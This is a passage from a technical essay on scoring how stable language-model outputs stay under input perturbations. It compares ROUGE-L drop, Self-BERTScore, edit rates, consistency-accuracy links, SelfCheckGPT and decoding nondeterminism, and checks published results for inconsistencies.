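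If the plan assigns weight T_uv to the match between segments u and v, and the cost of that match is c_uv, the drift of clean segment u is

$$d_u = \sum_v T_{uv}\, c_{uv}$$

Under the usual definition, the plan's weights add up to 1, so each of the two clean segments has a weight of 1/2 and the drifts are 0.025 and 0.005. Multiplying them by the number of segments recovers the costs of 0.05 and 0.01. Without this step, a long output would again dilute a local change.

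S²R² adds the average drift to a smooth maximum, which is a formula that comes close to the largest value in a list:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_u e^{\beta d_u}$$

The smooth maximum gets closer to the ordinary maximum as β increases. Suppose an output has 20 segments, 19 with a drift of 0.01 and one with a drift of 0.30. The average is about 0.02, but the smooth maximum with β = 50 is 0.30, which reflects the one badly altered segment. Training methods use a smooth maximum because it responds gradually to small changes in any segment. It would be awkward as a score, because two identical outputs with 20 segments would get (ln 20)/50, or about 0.06, whereas an ordinary maximum would give zero.

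Li and colleagues use this formula only for training. They feed the model the same reference text after the clean input and after the perturbed input, then compare the model's internal vectors. To score actual outputs, one would have to run an encoder on both outputs.

Averaging the token vectors also makes a single wrong word hard to detect. If one token in a ten-token segment changes and c is 0.9, the drift is roughly between 0.001 and 0.01, and is more likely to be near the lower end when the token vectors point in similar directions, as contextual ones tend to. Computing BERTScore separately for each segment would be more sensitive, because the segment with the wrong figure would have a 1 − SB of 0.01, ten times the value for the whole 100-token output. But a harmlessly reworded segment could still have a 1 − SB of 0.07, so using the worst segment's score reduces dilution but doesn't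 help distinguish errors from paraphrases. The worst segment's score is most useful when most of the wording is stable and one statement has changed a lot.

Li and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to segments that contain names, numbers, stated relations or the main conclusion, but they leave this to future work. They did try splitting the text with a T5 language model instead of at punctuation marks. This gave finer segments but took about 60 times as much computation.

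### Checking claims, figures and names

An entailment model judges whether one text follows from another. Running it in both directions can test whether two outputs make the same claims. Output A should pass because it and the clean output follow from each other. Output B should fail because a fall of 30 percent isn't a fall of 80 percent. If the perturbed output leaves out a finding, it still follows from the clean output, but the clean output no longer follows from it. The direction of the failure therefore also indicates whether the language model dropped a claim or added one.

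This method depends on a second model, which can make mistakes about numbers and negation. A single check on two long reports might overlook one wrong sentence, so it is safer to check each sentence against the whole of the other report. This takes more computation for long outputs, since two ten-sentence reports need 20 checks instead of two. Strict equivalence may also be more than a user needs, because a summary would fail for adding one correct detail.

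A simpler way to check figures is to extract them from both outputs and compare the lists. *FinNuE* recommends combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers. The lists match for output A but not for output B, regardless of how long the summaries are. The program has to treat equal quantities in different forms as the same, such as "1 week" and "7 days" or "110 million" and "0.11 billion", and its designer has to decide how much difference to allow for rounding.

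Names can be compared in the same way, with similar complications when one output has "the World Health Organization" and the other has "WHO". But the lists can match even when figures have been swapped, as in "deaths fell by 30 percent and costs rose by 10 percent" and "deaths fell by 10 percent and costs rose by 30 percent". They can also match when one output leaves out a "not".

### Whether averages can still rank models

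Defenders of similarity scores can reply that comparing two models doesn't require a verdict on each output. Over thousands of outputs, even a small effect should show up in the average, so a model that makes more errors should score worse. He and colleagues provide some support for this, since the average BERTScore fell when they negated more sentences. They also stress that their tests complement comparisons with human ratings and aren't a reason to abandon metrics like BERTScore. BLEU passed all their translation tests even though it agrees less closely with human ratings.

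The argument works if the models are otherwise alike. Suppose instead that under perturbation one model rewords 50 percent of its summaries and gets a figure wrong in 1 percent of all its summaries, while another rewords 10 percent and gets a figure wrong in 10 percent. With the values from the table, 1 − SB averages about 0.035 for the first model and 0.007 for the second. The second model therefore looks five times as stable, although it makes ten times as many factual errors. Testing more outputs would make both averages more precise, but the second model would still look more stable.

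So an average similarity score can rank models by how often they introduce errors only if the models that reword more also tend to make more mistakes. That link is plausible for typos and deletions, which can disturb both the wording and the facts. It is less plausible when comparing a model that copies sentences from the article with one that writes its own, because the second will naturally vary its wording more.

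## Where the three scores disagree

In the running example, the performance drop rate (PDR) and the edit rate both rank output A, the harmless paraphrase, as less stable than output B, the wrong figure, but by different amounts. The table leaves out Self-BERTScore because it depends on an encoder's vectors, which nobody can work out by hand.

| Output | ROUGE-L | PDR | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
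| Clean | 0.70 | – | – |
| A (harmless paraphrase) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| B (wrong figure) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

A's edit rate is nine times B's, but its PDR is only three times as high. On real summaries the two scores can be much further apart, though the number of edits limits how far ROUGE-L can fall.

### How far ROUGE-L can fall

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the output and the reference. Deleting one word from an output shortens the LCS by at most one word, because the other matched words stay in the same order. Inserting a word lengthens it by at most one. A substitution is a deletion followed by an insertion, so it also changes the length by at most one. So if turning y into y′ takes d edits, the LCS with the reference shrinks by at most d words.

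When the two outputs have the same length, the lengths in the ROUGE-L formula cancel out and

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y', r)}{\mathrm{LCS}(y, r)} \le \frac{d}{\mathrm{LCS}(y, r)}$$

Output B's PDR equals this limit. Its single edit removes one of the clean output's seven matched words, so its PDR is 1/7, or 0.14. For output A the limit is 9/7, which adds no constraint because a PDR can't exceed 1. The limit also holds when the lengths differ, because adding an unmatched word lowers F1 by less than losing a matched one does.

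Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the length of the clean output gives a version in terms of the edit rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR} \le \frac{\text{edit rate}}{\text{overlap}}$$

Here the overlap is the share of the clean output's words that belong to its LCS with the reference. With an edit rate of 0.05, the PDR is at most 0.07 if the overlap is 0.7, but it could be as high as 0.20 if the overlap is 0.25. A low edit rate therefore guarantees a small drop only if the clean output was close to the reference.

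A PDR of zero does not guarantee that the two outputs are the same. Suppose the reference is "deaths fell sharply but side effects doubled", the clean output is "deaths fell sharply" and the perturbed output is "side effects doubled". Each output matches three words of the reference, so ROUGE-L is 0.6 for both and the PDR is zero. But the outputs have no words in common, so the edit rate is 1.

If the outputs before and after a perturbation each match more than half of the reference, they must match some of the same words. For example, two outputs that each match seven words of a ten-word reference share at least four of them. Summaries usually match well under half of the reference. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (2023), five models have ROUGE-L scores between 0.33 and 0.35 on the Gigaword news collection. At that level, a model could replace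 every word of a summary without changing its ROUGE-L.

### One experiment with all three scores

Li and colleagues' May 2026 paper is a good test of how often this happens, because they computed all three scores for the same outputs. They trained BART on two news collections, CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries reuse much of the article's wording, and XSum, where they reword more. They also trained a T5 model and the larger Mistral-7B to summarise biomedical articles from PubMed.

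They tested three perturbations: synonyms, paraphrase, and typos combined with word deletions. They compared S²R², their own segment-based training method, with two older methods, R3F and SMART, which penalise a model during training if small changes to its input representation alter its predictions.

The scores disagree about which training method works best. These are the averages over the three perturbations for Mistral-7B on PubMed:

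| Training method | PDR | 1 − SB | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 0.130 | 0.519 | 0.390 |
| SMART | 0.124 | 0.488 | 0.390 |
| S²R² | 0.075 | 0.553 | 0.455 |

S²R² has the smallest loss of ROUGE-L, but its outputs changed the most in both meaning and wording, even though it is designed to preserve meaning. Based on this table, a hospital would choose S²R² if it wants summaries that stay close to the references, or SMART if it wants summaries that change little when the input is perturbed.

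BART's results on CNN/DailyMail follow the same pattern, with smaller gaps. S²R² has the lower average PDR (0.0026 with absolute values, against 0.0065 for SMART), while SMART has the lower 1 − SB (0.182 against 0.196) and the lower edit rate (0.387 against 0.404). The table has no margins of error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

The scores can also differ on which perturbation is worst. For BART trained with S²R² on XSum, the PDR was highest for typos and deletions, at 0.035, and lowest for paraphrase, at 0.007. But 1 − SB was by far the highest for paraphrase, at 0.377. Deleting words from an article can remove facts that the reference mentions, whereas a paraphrased article still contains those facts and mainly leads the model to word them differently. The choice of score would therefore change which inputs someone cleaned up first.

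Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, found a similar reversal with a different pair of measures. They gave the older language model GPT-2 Wikipedia text perturbed at a strength of 30 percent. Replacing words with synonyms changed the outputs slightly more than shuffling a stretch of tokens did, with normalised Levenshtein distances of 0.42 and 0.39. But shuffling caused a larger increase in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. It rose from 3.9 on clean text to 6.0 with shuffling and 5.4 with synonyms. Chan and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness based on one measure can mislead.

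### Most words changed, but hardly any drop

The widest split in Li and colleagues' results comes from BART on paraphrased CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Training method | PDR | 1 − SB | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 0.0872 | 0.7507 | 0.8597 |
| SMART | 0.0176 | 0.4176 | 0.8806 |
| S²R² | 0.0057 | 0.4470 | 0.8892 |

With S²R², the number of edits was 89 percent of the summary's length, but ROUGE-L changed by about half a percent. The high edit rate is unsurprising because a model that has learned to reuse an article's wording will reuse the paraphraser's wording when someone paraphrases the article.

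S²R²'s tiny PDR of 0.0057 is harder to explain, because the references were written for the original articles and should match the new wording less well. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024), paraphrasing articles from the same source lowered the ROUGE-L of four language models by 7 to 14 percent. R3F's 9 percent drop is in that range. With S²R², gains on some articles may have offset losses on others, or the new summaries may have matched different parts of the references. The PDR doesn't distinguish these cases from one in which every summary stayed equally good.

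R3F has the lowest edit rate of the three methods but ranks last by a wide margin on the other two scores. The edit rates are all high and barely differ between methods, while 1 − SB clearly separates R3F from the others. So Self-BERTScore can add information that an edit count lacks, even though the two were almost interchangeable in Gröner and Chiou's study of edited summaries.

Tran provides some further evidence, from perturbed inputs rather than outputs, that embeddings and edit counts measure different things. Over 313 pairs of texts, the judge model's verdicts on whether the meaning was the same had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings and −0.37 with their edit distance. Tran describes edit distance as nearly independent of the verdict, which seems too strong for a correlation of −0.37, but cosine similarity did correlate more strongly with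 the verdicts.

### Few words changed, but a large drop

T5 on PubMed shows the opposite pattern, again with S²R². Typos and deletions in the articles left most of the summaries' wording intact (edit rate 0.0766, 1 − SB 0.1281) but lowered their ROUGE-L by almost a third (PDR 0.3229).

Li and colleagues suggest that the drop may partly reflect valid paraphrase, since the outputs stayed close to each other on the other two scores. (Their text places the high PDR under the paraphrase perturbation, but the table leaves that entry blank and lists 0.3229 under typos and deletions.)

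The limit on the PDR provides a test of this explanation. With an edit rate of 0.0766, the PDR can reach 0.3229 only if the overlap is at most 0.0766/0.3229, or about 24 percent. In a 100-word summary with 24 matched words, that PDR means losing about eight matches. The edit rate allows only about eight edits, so nearly every edit would have to remove a matched word.

With a lower overlap, fewer edits need to remove a match to produce this result, but the result is just as odd. With 12 matched words, about four of the eight edits would have to remove a match, although matched words make up only an eighth of the summary. If edits fell on words at random and created no new matches, the PDR would roughly equal the edit rate. Here it is four times as high, so the edits must have removed matched words about four times as often as chance would predict.

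This reasoning is only approximate because the figures are averages over many articles. If Li and colleagues averaged the PDRs of individual articles, a few summaries with hardly any overlap could account for much of the drop. The edits may also have occurred mostly in unusually long or short summaries.

Still, harmless rewording alone doesn't explain why the edits would fall so heavily on words that appear in the references. Perhaps the matched words included many drug and disease names, and typos in these names led the model to get them wrong. In that case, the drop would reflect real errors. With only about eight edits per 100 words, a person could quickly check a sample of summaries by reading just the changed words.

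### When the disagreement comes from the scale

Some disagreements between scores come from how people report them. For example, Li and colleagues' edit rates are further evidence that they rescaled BERTScore. For Mistral-7B trained with R3F, typos and deletions gave an edit rate of 0.25 and a 1 − SB of 0.50. If about three quarters of the words stayed the same and kept nearly the same vectors, their best matches would score close to 1. Without rescaling, 1 − SB would then be only about 0.25, even if the changed words had a cosine of zero with every word in the other output. With rescaling, it could easily reach 0.50.

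The scale also affects how far BERTScore seems to depart from scores based on matching words. *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* reports that paraphrasing the articles lowered ROUGE-L by 7 to 14 percent but lowered BERTScore against the reference by less than 0.4 percent. This gap may be largely due to scale, so it doesn't show that only the wording suffered. Suppose the clean summaries had an average BERTScore of 0.87, close to the 0.87 to 0.89 that *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* reports for Gigaword. The largest of the four BERTScore falls, 0.388 percent, would then be 0.0034. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 would change the starting score to 0.235 and the fall to 0.020, which is more than 8 percent and within the range of the ROUGE-L falls.

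*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind as its central finding. Most of the models' answers shared almost no n-grams with the references, but each model's average BERTScore F1 was between 0.833 and 0.848, which the paper interprets as high semantic alignment. However, random sentence pairs score about 0.83 with RoBERTa-large. If the paper used that encoder, rescaling against this baseline would give scores of only 0.02 to 0.11, which would be little evidence that the answers were close to the references in meaning.

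A mislabelled column can also create a false disagreement. In Li and colleagues' table of results for BART on collections it hadn't been trained on, the columns headed 1 − SB list 1.034 and 1.146 for SMART under paraphrase. These are almost certainly edit rates, although 1 − SB can exceed 1 after rescaling, because a pair that scores below the baseline gets a negative SB.

In the same table, the headings "1 − SB" and "edit rate" seem to be swapped over the individual perturbations, because the figures under each heading match the average listed for the other. When Li and colleagues trained BART with S²R² on CNN/DailyMail and tested it on PubMed, the three figures under "1 − SB" were 0.2594, 0.2361 and 0.7771. Their average is 0.4242, the average listed for the edit rate. The three figures under "edit rate" average 0.1866, the average listed for 1 − SB. Edit rates above 1 are possible if Li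 and colleagues divided by the length of the clean output.

### Adding the scores together

Li and colleagues combine the three scores into one:

$$0.8\,(1 - \mathrm{SB}) + 0.1\,|\mathrm{PDR}| + 0.1 \times \text{edit rate}$$

They call this weighted combination a heuristic and accept that others are possible. They give the most weight to 1 − SB because their method is meant to preserve meaning. With these weights, a rise of 0.01 in 1 − SB offsets a fall of 0.08 in either of the other scores.

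Combining the three scores into one weighted number makes it easy to rank methods, but the weights don't show how much each score affects the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this problem in indices such as university league tables. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one component can make up for another, but a component's influence on the result also depends on how widely its values vary and how strongly it correlates with the other components.

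Li and colleagues' main results illustrate the effect of variation. The next table covers the 11 combinations of model, collection and training method that have an average PDR.

| Score | Lowest to highest average | Range × weight | Same, with BERTScore not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − SB | 0.18 to 0.62 | 0.354 | 0.060 |
| PDR | 0.001 to 0.130 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Edit rate | 0.39 to 0.76 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

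The weight on 1 − SB is eight times the weight on the PDR, but its range contributes 27 times as much as the PDR's. The last column assumes that Li and colleagues rescaled BERTScore with a baseline of 0.83 and reverses that rescaling, which shrinks the contribution of 1 − SB to less than twice that of the edit rate. Applying the same formula and weights to BERTScores computed with the default settings would produce a very different measure.

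*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) also uses a sum with hand-picked weights to measure how much an edited prompt differs from the original. The sum is 0.60 × (1 − BERTScore) plus 0.40 × the probability, according to an entailment model, that the two prompts are not equivalent. If BERTScore isn't rescaled and stays above 0.83, the first term adds at most about 0.10. The second can add up to 0.40, about four times as much, despite its smaller weight.

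Equal weights wouldn't necessarily give equal influence either. Paruolo and colleagues describe an index with three equally weighted components of equal variance. Two of them have a correlation of 0.7, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Each of the correlated components has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, compared with 0.23 for the third. 1 − SB and the edit rate both compare the outputs with each other and often rise together, so with equal weights each could influence a combined score more than the PDR does.

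In a weighted sum, a good result on one score can also offset a bad one on another. Suppose one model has a PDR of 0.5, a 1 − SB of 0.20 and an edit rate of 0.40, for a total of 0.25. Another has a PDR of zero, a 1 − SB of 0.27 and an edit rate of 0.40, for a total of 0.256. The first model's total is slightly better, even though its ROUGE-L fell by half while the second model's didn't fall.

Two of the combined scores in the main table also don't fit the formula. T5 trained with S²R² has a combined score of 0.2355 but no average PDR in the table. The 1 − SB and edit rate terms account for 0.154 of the score, so the average PDR would have to be 0.81. The values for the first two perturbations are only 0.32 and 0.16, so the value for paraphrase would have to be at least 1.96. Only a negative PDR can have an absolute value that large, which means ROUGE-L would have had to roughly triple under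 paraphrase. That is less likely than an error in the table.

The other mismatch affects the comparison of methods. For Mistral-7B trained with S²R², the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5530 + 0.1 × 0.0749 + 0.1 × 0.4550 = 0.495, but the table has 0.4419. That is exactly SMART's score in the row above, so it may be a copying mistake. The next column supports this. It adds a penalty for how far training moved the model from its starting point, which should be about 0.06 here, going by the other rows. The total in that column is 0.553, about 0.06 above 0.495. Li and colleagues describe S²R² as comparable to the strongest rival on this combined score, but with 0.495 it would come last of the three, behind R3F at 0.467.

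## Whether consistency predicts quality and matches human judgement

Self-comparison needs no reference, so it would be very useful if it could predict how much a perturbation lowers quality. It might also replace a human reader, if people agreed with it about which outputs are alike. A score that does one of these well could still do the other badly. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept that consistency may help to predict accuracy, but they treat it as a separate property and test measures of it against people's judgements of meaning.

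### Consistency in place of references

Niu and colleagues proposed the first use in 2020. They tested their measure of consistency, BLEU between the translations of the clean and the perturbed input, on translation between English and German, French, Finnish and Japanese, in both directions. For each of the eight directions, they trained three models that split words into tokens differently. They misspelled 5 to 20 percent of the words and, in separate runs, changed the letter case of 30 to 90 percent of the sentences, for example by putting a whole sentence in capitals.

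The English-to-German models scored almost the same on clean text but differed in consistency. With one word in ten misspelled, consistency was 60.59 out of 100 for the model with ordinary byte-pair encoding and 70.74 for the one with BPE-dropout, which varies how words are split during training. The BPE-dropout model also had the higher ROBUST ratio. Over all models, perturbations and noise levels, the Pearson correlation between consistency and ROBUST was between 0.91 and 0.98 within each language pair.

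Some of that correlation is almost automatic, because adding typos both changes a translation more and makes it worse. A fairer test keeps the amount of noise fixed. The paper's main results allow 15 such comparisons, each between three models with the same languages and perturbation. Consistency and ROBUST rank the models in the same order in 14 of them. In the other, English to Japanese with changed letter case, the top two models swap places but are less than a point apart on both measures.

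Consistency scores are much harder to interpret than the ranking. Under misspelling, BPE-dropout had a consistency of 63 for English to Japanese and lost 9 percent of its BLEU score, while ordinary byte-pair encoding had a higher consistency of 72 for English to French but lost 18 percent. So no single consistency score shows that a model is robust to misspelling in every language.

Niu and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this class of models", which differ only in how they split words. BPE-dropout was more consistent on artificial typos, but they found that it had no steady advantage in translating text by real users, which contains natural typos, emojis and grammatical errors. They suggest that the training data may already have covered the common misspellings.

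Three years later, Hsu and colleagues, including Niu, used the same measure of consistency and found a weaker link with robustness. They trained models on an earlier model's translations and also tried BPE-dropout again. The table gives averages for English into German, Russian and Japanese.

| Training method | Consistency under misspelling | Quality lost (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.8 | 0.81 |
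| BPE-dropout | 71.9 | 0.55 |
| With an earlier model's translations | 70.4 | 0.87 |

Training with BPE-dropout and training on an earlier model's translations both raised consistency by about five points, but only BPE-dropout reduced the loss of quality. This is probably because BPE-dropout shows the model unusual word fragments like those that typos produce, so the model handles typos better and its output changes less. An earlier model's translations are more uniform than human ones, so a model trained on them tends to settle on one wording, which makes its outputs more alike without making it any better at reading misspelled words. When Hsu and colleagues retrained such a model from a different random starting point, 28 percent of its German translations stayed identical, compared with 14 percent under ordinary training.

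Consistency can predict robustness when models differ mainly in how well they handle the perturbation, but it is a much weaker predictor when they differ in how varied their wording is.

### Consistency and accuracy

Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *RCScore*, looked for a link between consistency and accuracy in more recent models. They tested ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on problems from four mathematics and science benchmarks. They kept each problem the same and phrased the instruction after it as a statement, a question, an exclamation or a command. The command began "Solve the problem step by step", and the exclamation began "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"

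The style of the instruction shifted accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. This largest shift was for Qwen 2.5 72B on AIME, a mathematics competition, where it solved 30 percent of the problems when the instruction was phrased as a statement and 13.3 percent when it was phrased as an exclamation. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems, and the model's choice of words was partly random. With greedy decoding, where a model always takes the most probable token, the largest shift was 10 points.

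To compare the four outputs for a problem, Jang and colleagues average three scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- Structurality pairs up sentences using BERTScore, then measures how many grammatical patterns the paired sentences share. A pattern consists of a word's part of speech, its grammatical role and the part of speech of the word it depends on.
- Lexicality is the average of ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity between two lists of word counts, with extra weight for rare words.
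- Coherence measures whether matching passages come in the same order and position. It falls steeply when the passages have little content in common.

Jang and colleagues compute these measures for all six pairs of outputs and call the average Cross-Response Similarity. Its Pearson correlation with accuracy over the 40 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.73 with greedy decoding and 0.66 in the more random setting. With greedy decoding, the correlation for lexicality alone was 0.79. They conclude that consistency is a valuable proxy for accuracy.

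However, the 40 combinations mix easy and hard benchmarks. The paper reports enough results to calculate the correlation separately for each benchmark, and the calculation here uses the results from greedy decoding.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Average similarity | Correlation across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 4% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| AIME | 15% | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
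| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89% | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Outputs are more alike on the easier benchmarks, probably because a simple arithmetic problem has a short, standard solution that most models get right and write in much the same way each time. This alone would produce a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy across all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Within each benchmark, the correlation is positive but weaker. With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.63 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only the one for MATH-500 does. So there is only weak evidence that more consistent models are also more accurate on the same benchmark.

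Consistency can be a poor proxy for quality. On AIME with greedy decoding, Gemma 3 12B had the highest similarity of the ten models, at 0.57, and the lowest accuracy. It solved one problem in 30 regardless of instruction style, compared with six or seven in the more random setting. Greedy decoding may have caused it to generate repetitive text, which would make its outputs both similar and useless.

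Two texts can have high similarity without being about the same thing. To illustrate the score, Jang and colleagues compare a passage on analysing algorithms with one on evaluating mathematical proofs. The passages share most of their sentence structure and many of their words, and their similarity score is 0.64. Only three of the 40 greedy averages in the experiment were higher. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their scores against human judgements.

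### What agreement says about a single answer

Even when consistency correlates with quality across models, it can be weak evidence that a particular answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both inputs, as in the example of Australia's capital.

When each question has one correct answer, agreement between outputs limits how much accuracy can change, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is. If a model gives the same answer to the clean and perturbed versions of a share s of the questions, its accuracy on the two versions can differ by at most 1 − s, because only changed answers can affect the difference. For example, if 90 percent of answers stay the same, accuracy can change by at most 10 points, but that could be a fall from 85 to 75 percent or from 15 to 5 percent.

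Disagreement proves more. Two different answers to such a question can't both be right, so every changed answer involves at least one error. If a is the accuracy on clean inputs and a′ the accuracy on perturbed ones, then

$$\frac{a + a'}{2} \le \frac{1 + s}{2}$$

A model that changes 30 percent of its answers when the input is perturbed has an average accuracy of at most 85 percent across the two sets of answers, because two different answers to the same question can't both be correct. If it never changes an answer, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. This limit doesn't apply to summaries, because two different summaries can both be correct.

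Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used disagreement between a model's outputs to detect invented facts. They reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, whereas made-up details will vary from one output to the next. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then used random sampling to generate 20 more versions of each from the same prompt, without perturbing the input.

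In the BERTScore version of the method, each sentence of the original passage takes its best match in each of the other versions. The score for sentence i is

$$S(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k B(r_i, s_k^n)$$

where B is BERTScore, rᵢ is the sentence, sₖⁿ is sentence k of version n, and N is 20. A high score means that the other versions contain nothing similar, which suggests an invention.

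Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found only 27 percent fully accurate. The next table gives the Pearson correlation between these labels, averaged over each passage, and the scores from five comparison methods. In the last column, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaces the 20 versions.

| Method of comparison | With the model's own versions | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
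| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice questions about the passage | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word in each sentence | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Asking a language model if the text supports the sentence | 0.78 | 0.86 |

BERTScore did as well with the model's own outputs as with a correct text, but this is little evidence for self-comparison because the last two rows show that it used both poorly. With the model's own versions, it came last of the five methods, behind even the check for a rare word. A name or date that appears in none of the other versions can show that a sentence is invented, but BERTScore averages it with the rest of the sentence. The word check does badly with Wikipedia because a single paragraph is too short to show which words are rare.

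The BERTScore version has done less well on some newer models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than S²R², tested it with five extra outputs per question. On question answering, its AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.71 and 0.73 for two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.60 for two Qwen3 models (guessing gives 0.5). For XSum summaries, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as right or wrong, so labelling mistakes may account for some of the poor results.

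In the same tests, a measure based on the probabilities that each model assigned to its own words did at least as well on question answering for all four models, and it needs only one output. When those probabilities are available, comparing several outputs with BERTScore may add computation without finding more errors.

### Comparing the scores with readers

A measure that predicts accuracy poorly could still be good at measuring whether two outputs mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues tested this with 2,976 people in the United States. They took 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts from real chatbot users, and assigned each to one of three small models. The model answered each prompt ten times, giving 45 pairs of responses per prompt.

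Each participant rated five pairs of texts from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). A rating of 3 meant that the texts were roughly equivalent but some important information differed or was missing. On this scale, output A in the running example should get a 4 or 5 when compared with the clean output, and output B should get at most a 3.

At least five people rated each pair, and Wu and colleagues averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and the lowest. (The paper gives the number of different pairs as 2,938 in one place and 756 in another, but only the larger number fits the 14,880 ratings at about five per pair.) They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the ratings and four automatic scores, but did not test edit distance. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each whole response into a single embedding.

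| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Stories | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Real users | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama | Stories | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Real users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | Stories | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Real users | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

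BERTScore has the lowest overall correlation of the four, although the differences are small and it does best for Mistral. This is some evidence against the view that Self-BERTScore measures meaning while n-gram scores measure only wording, because a measure of meaning should match the readers clearly better than BLEU does. BERTScore's advantage over BLEU in scoring the quality of single translations doesn't seem to carry over to measuring how similar two responses are.

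A Spearman correlation of 0.71 means, very roughly, that the score and the readers agree three times out of four on which of two pairs of responses is more alike. For the real users' prompts, BERTScore's correlation is about 0.6, which corresponds to agreement seven times out of ten. The drop may be partly because responses to these prompts were longer on average. Short answers to a simple question that mean the same thing often use the same words, so almost any score works for them.

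Shared subject matter can also inflate a score based on embeddings. Ten responses to a prompt asking for a unique dessert recipe had a consistency of 0.63 according to USE, but only 0.30 according to readers' ratings. The recipes presumably shared baking vocabulary, while a reader would notice that they were for different desserts. Clean and perturbed summaries of one article also share a subject, so their scores could be inflated in the same way.

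People's ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In a trial with 20 participants, three rated a pair of identical responses below 5, and one gave it a 0. Wu and colleagues report moderate agreement between raters in the main study (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect), but they calculated this after removing the most extreme ratings, so agreement among the raw ratings must have been lower. No score can match noisy ratings perfectly, but noise alone doesn't explain why, for Gemma and Llama, all four scores match people's ratings so much better on stories than on real users' prompts.

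Wu and colleagues also tried to predict the readers' ratings without comparing any responses. For each token in a response, they computed four measures of the model's confidence, such as the token's probability or its margin over the next most likely token. They took the minimum, maximum, sum and average of each measure over the response, and fitted a weighted sum of these 16 numbers to the ratings. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.82 with how consistent readers found the responses, compared with 0.81 for USE. Scoring 1,000 responses this way took 0.004 seconds, compared with 2,649 seconds for BERTScore.

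The weighted sum had an advantage over USE because it was fitted to human ratings. It also requires access to the model's internal figures, which companies often don't provide. More importantly for a perturbation test, it estimates how much a model's responses to a prompt tend to vary, so it can't show whether a particular perturbed output means the same as the clean one.

All the responses in the study came from repeated runs of the same unperturbed prompt. The results are still relevant because readers would have the same task when comparing a clean and a perturbed output, but the differences they would see may not be the same. Rerunning a prompt mostly changes the wording and the choice of details, while a typo in a drug's name can make the model write about another drug in otherwise identical sentences. A score that agrees with readers about ordinary variation could still miss that error.

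## How much of the difference the perturbation caused

Suppose a model summarises the drug trial as "the drug cut deaths" when the input is clean and as "the drug reduced deaths" when the input has a typo. The typo may not have caused the change, because the model might also have changed its wording between two runs on the clean input. The average difference between repeated outputs for the same clean input is called the noise floor. Only the part of a difference above this floor is evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

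### Outputs that differ without a perturbation

A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "cut" has a score of 2, "reduced" has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, "cut" has a probability of 0.73, so two runs on the same input produce different words about 39 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "cut" to 0.88. Each token also affects the ones after it, so differences build up over a long output.

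Repeated runs on the same input often give different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where decoding is greedy and the outputs should be identical. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by as much as 15 percent between the best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's ten outputs were never all identical, and its final answer stayed the same in all ten runs for only half of the questions.

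Longer outputs tended to be less repeatable, which is bad news for tests that use summaries.

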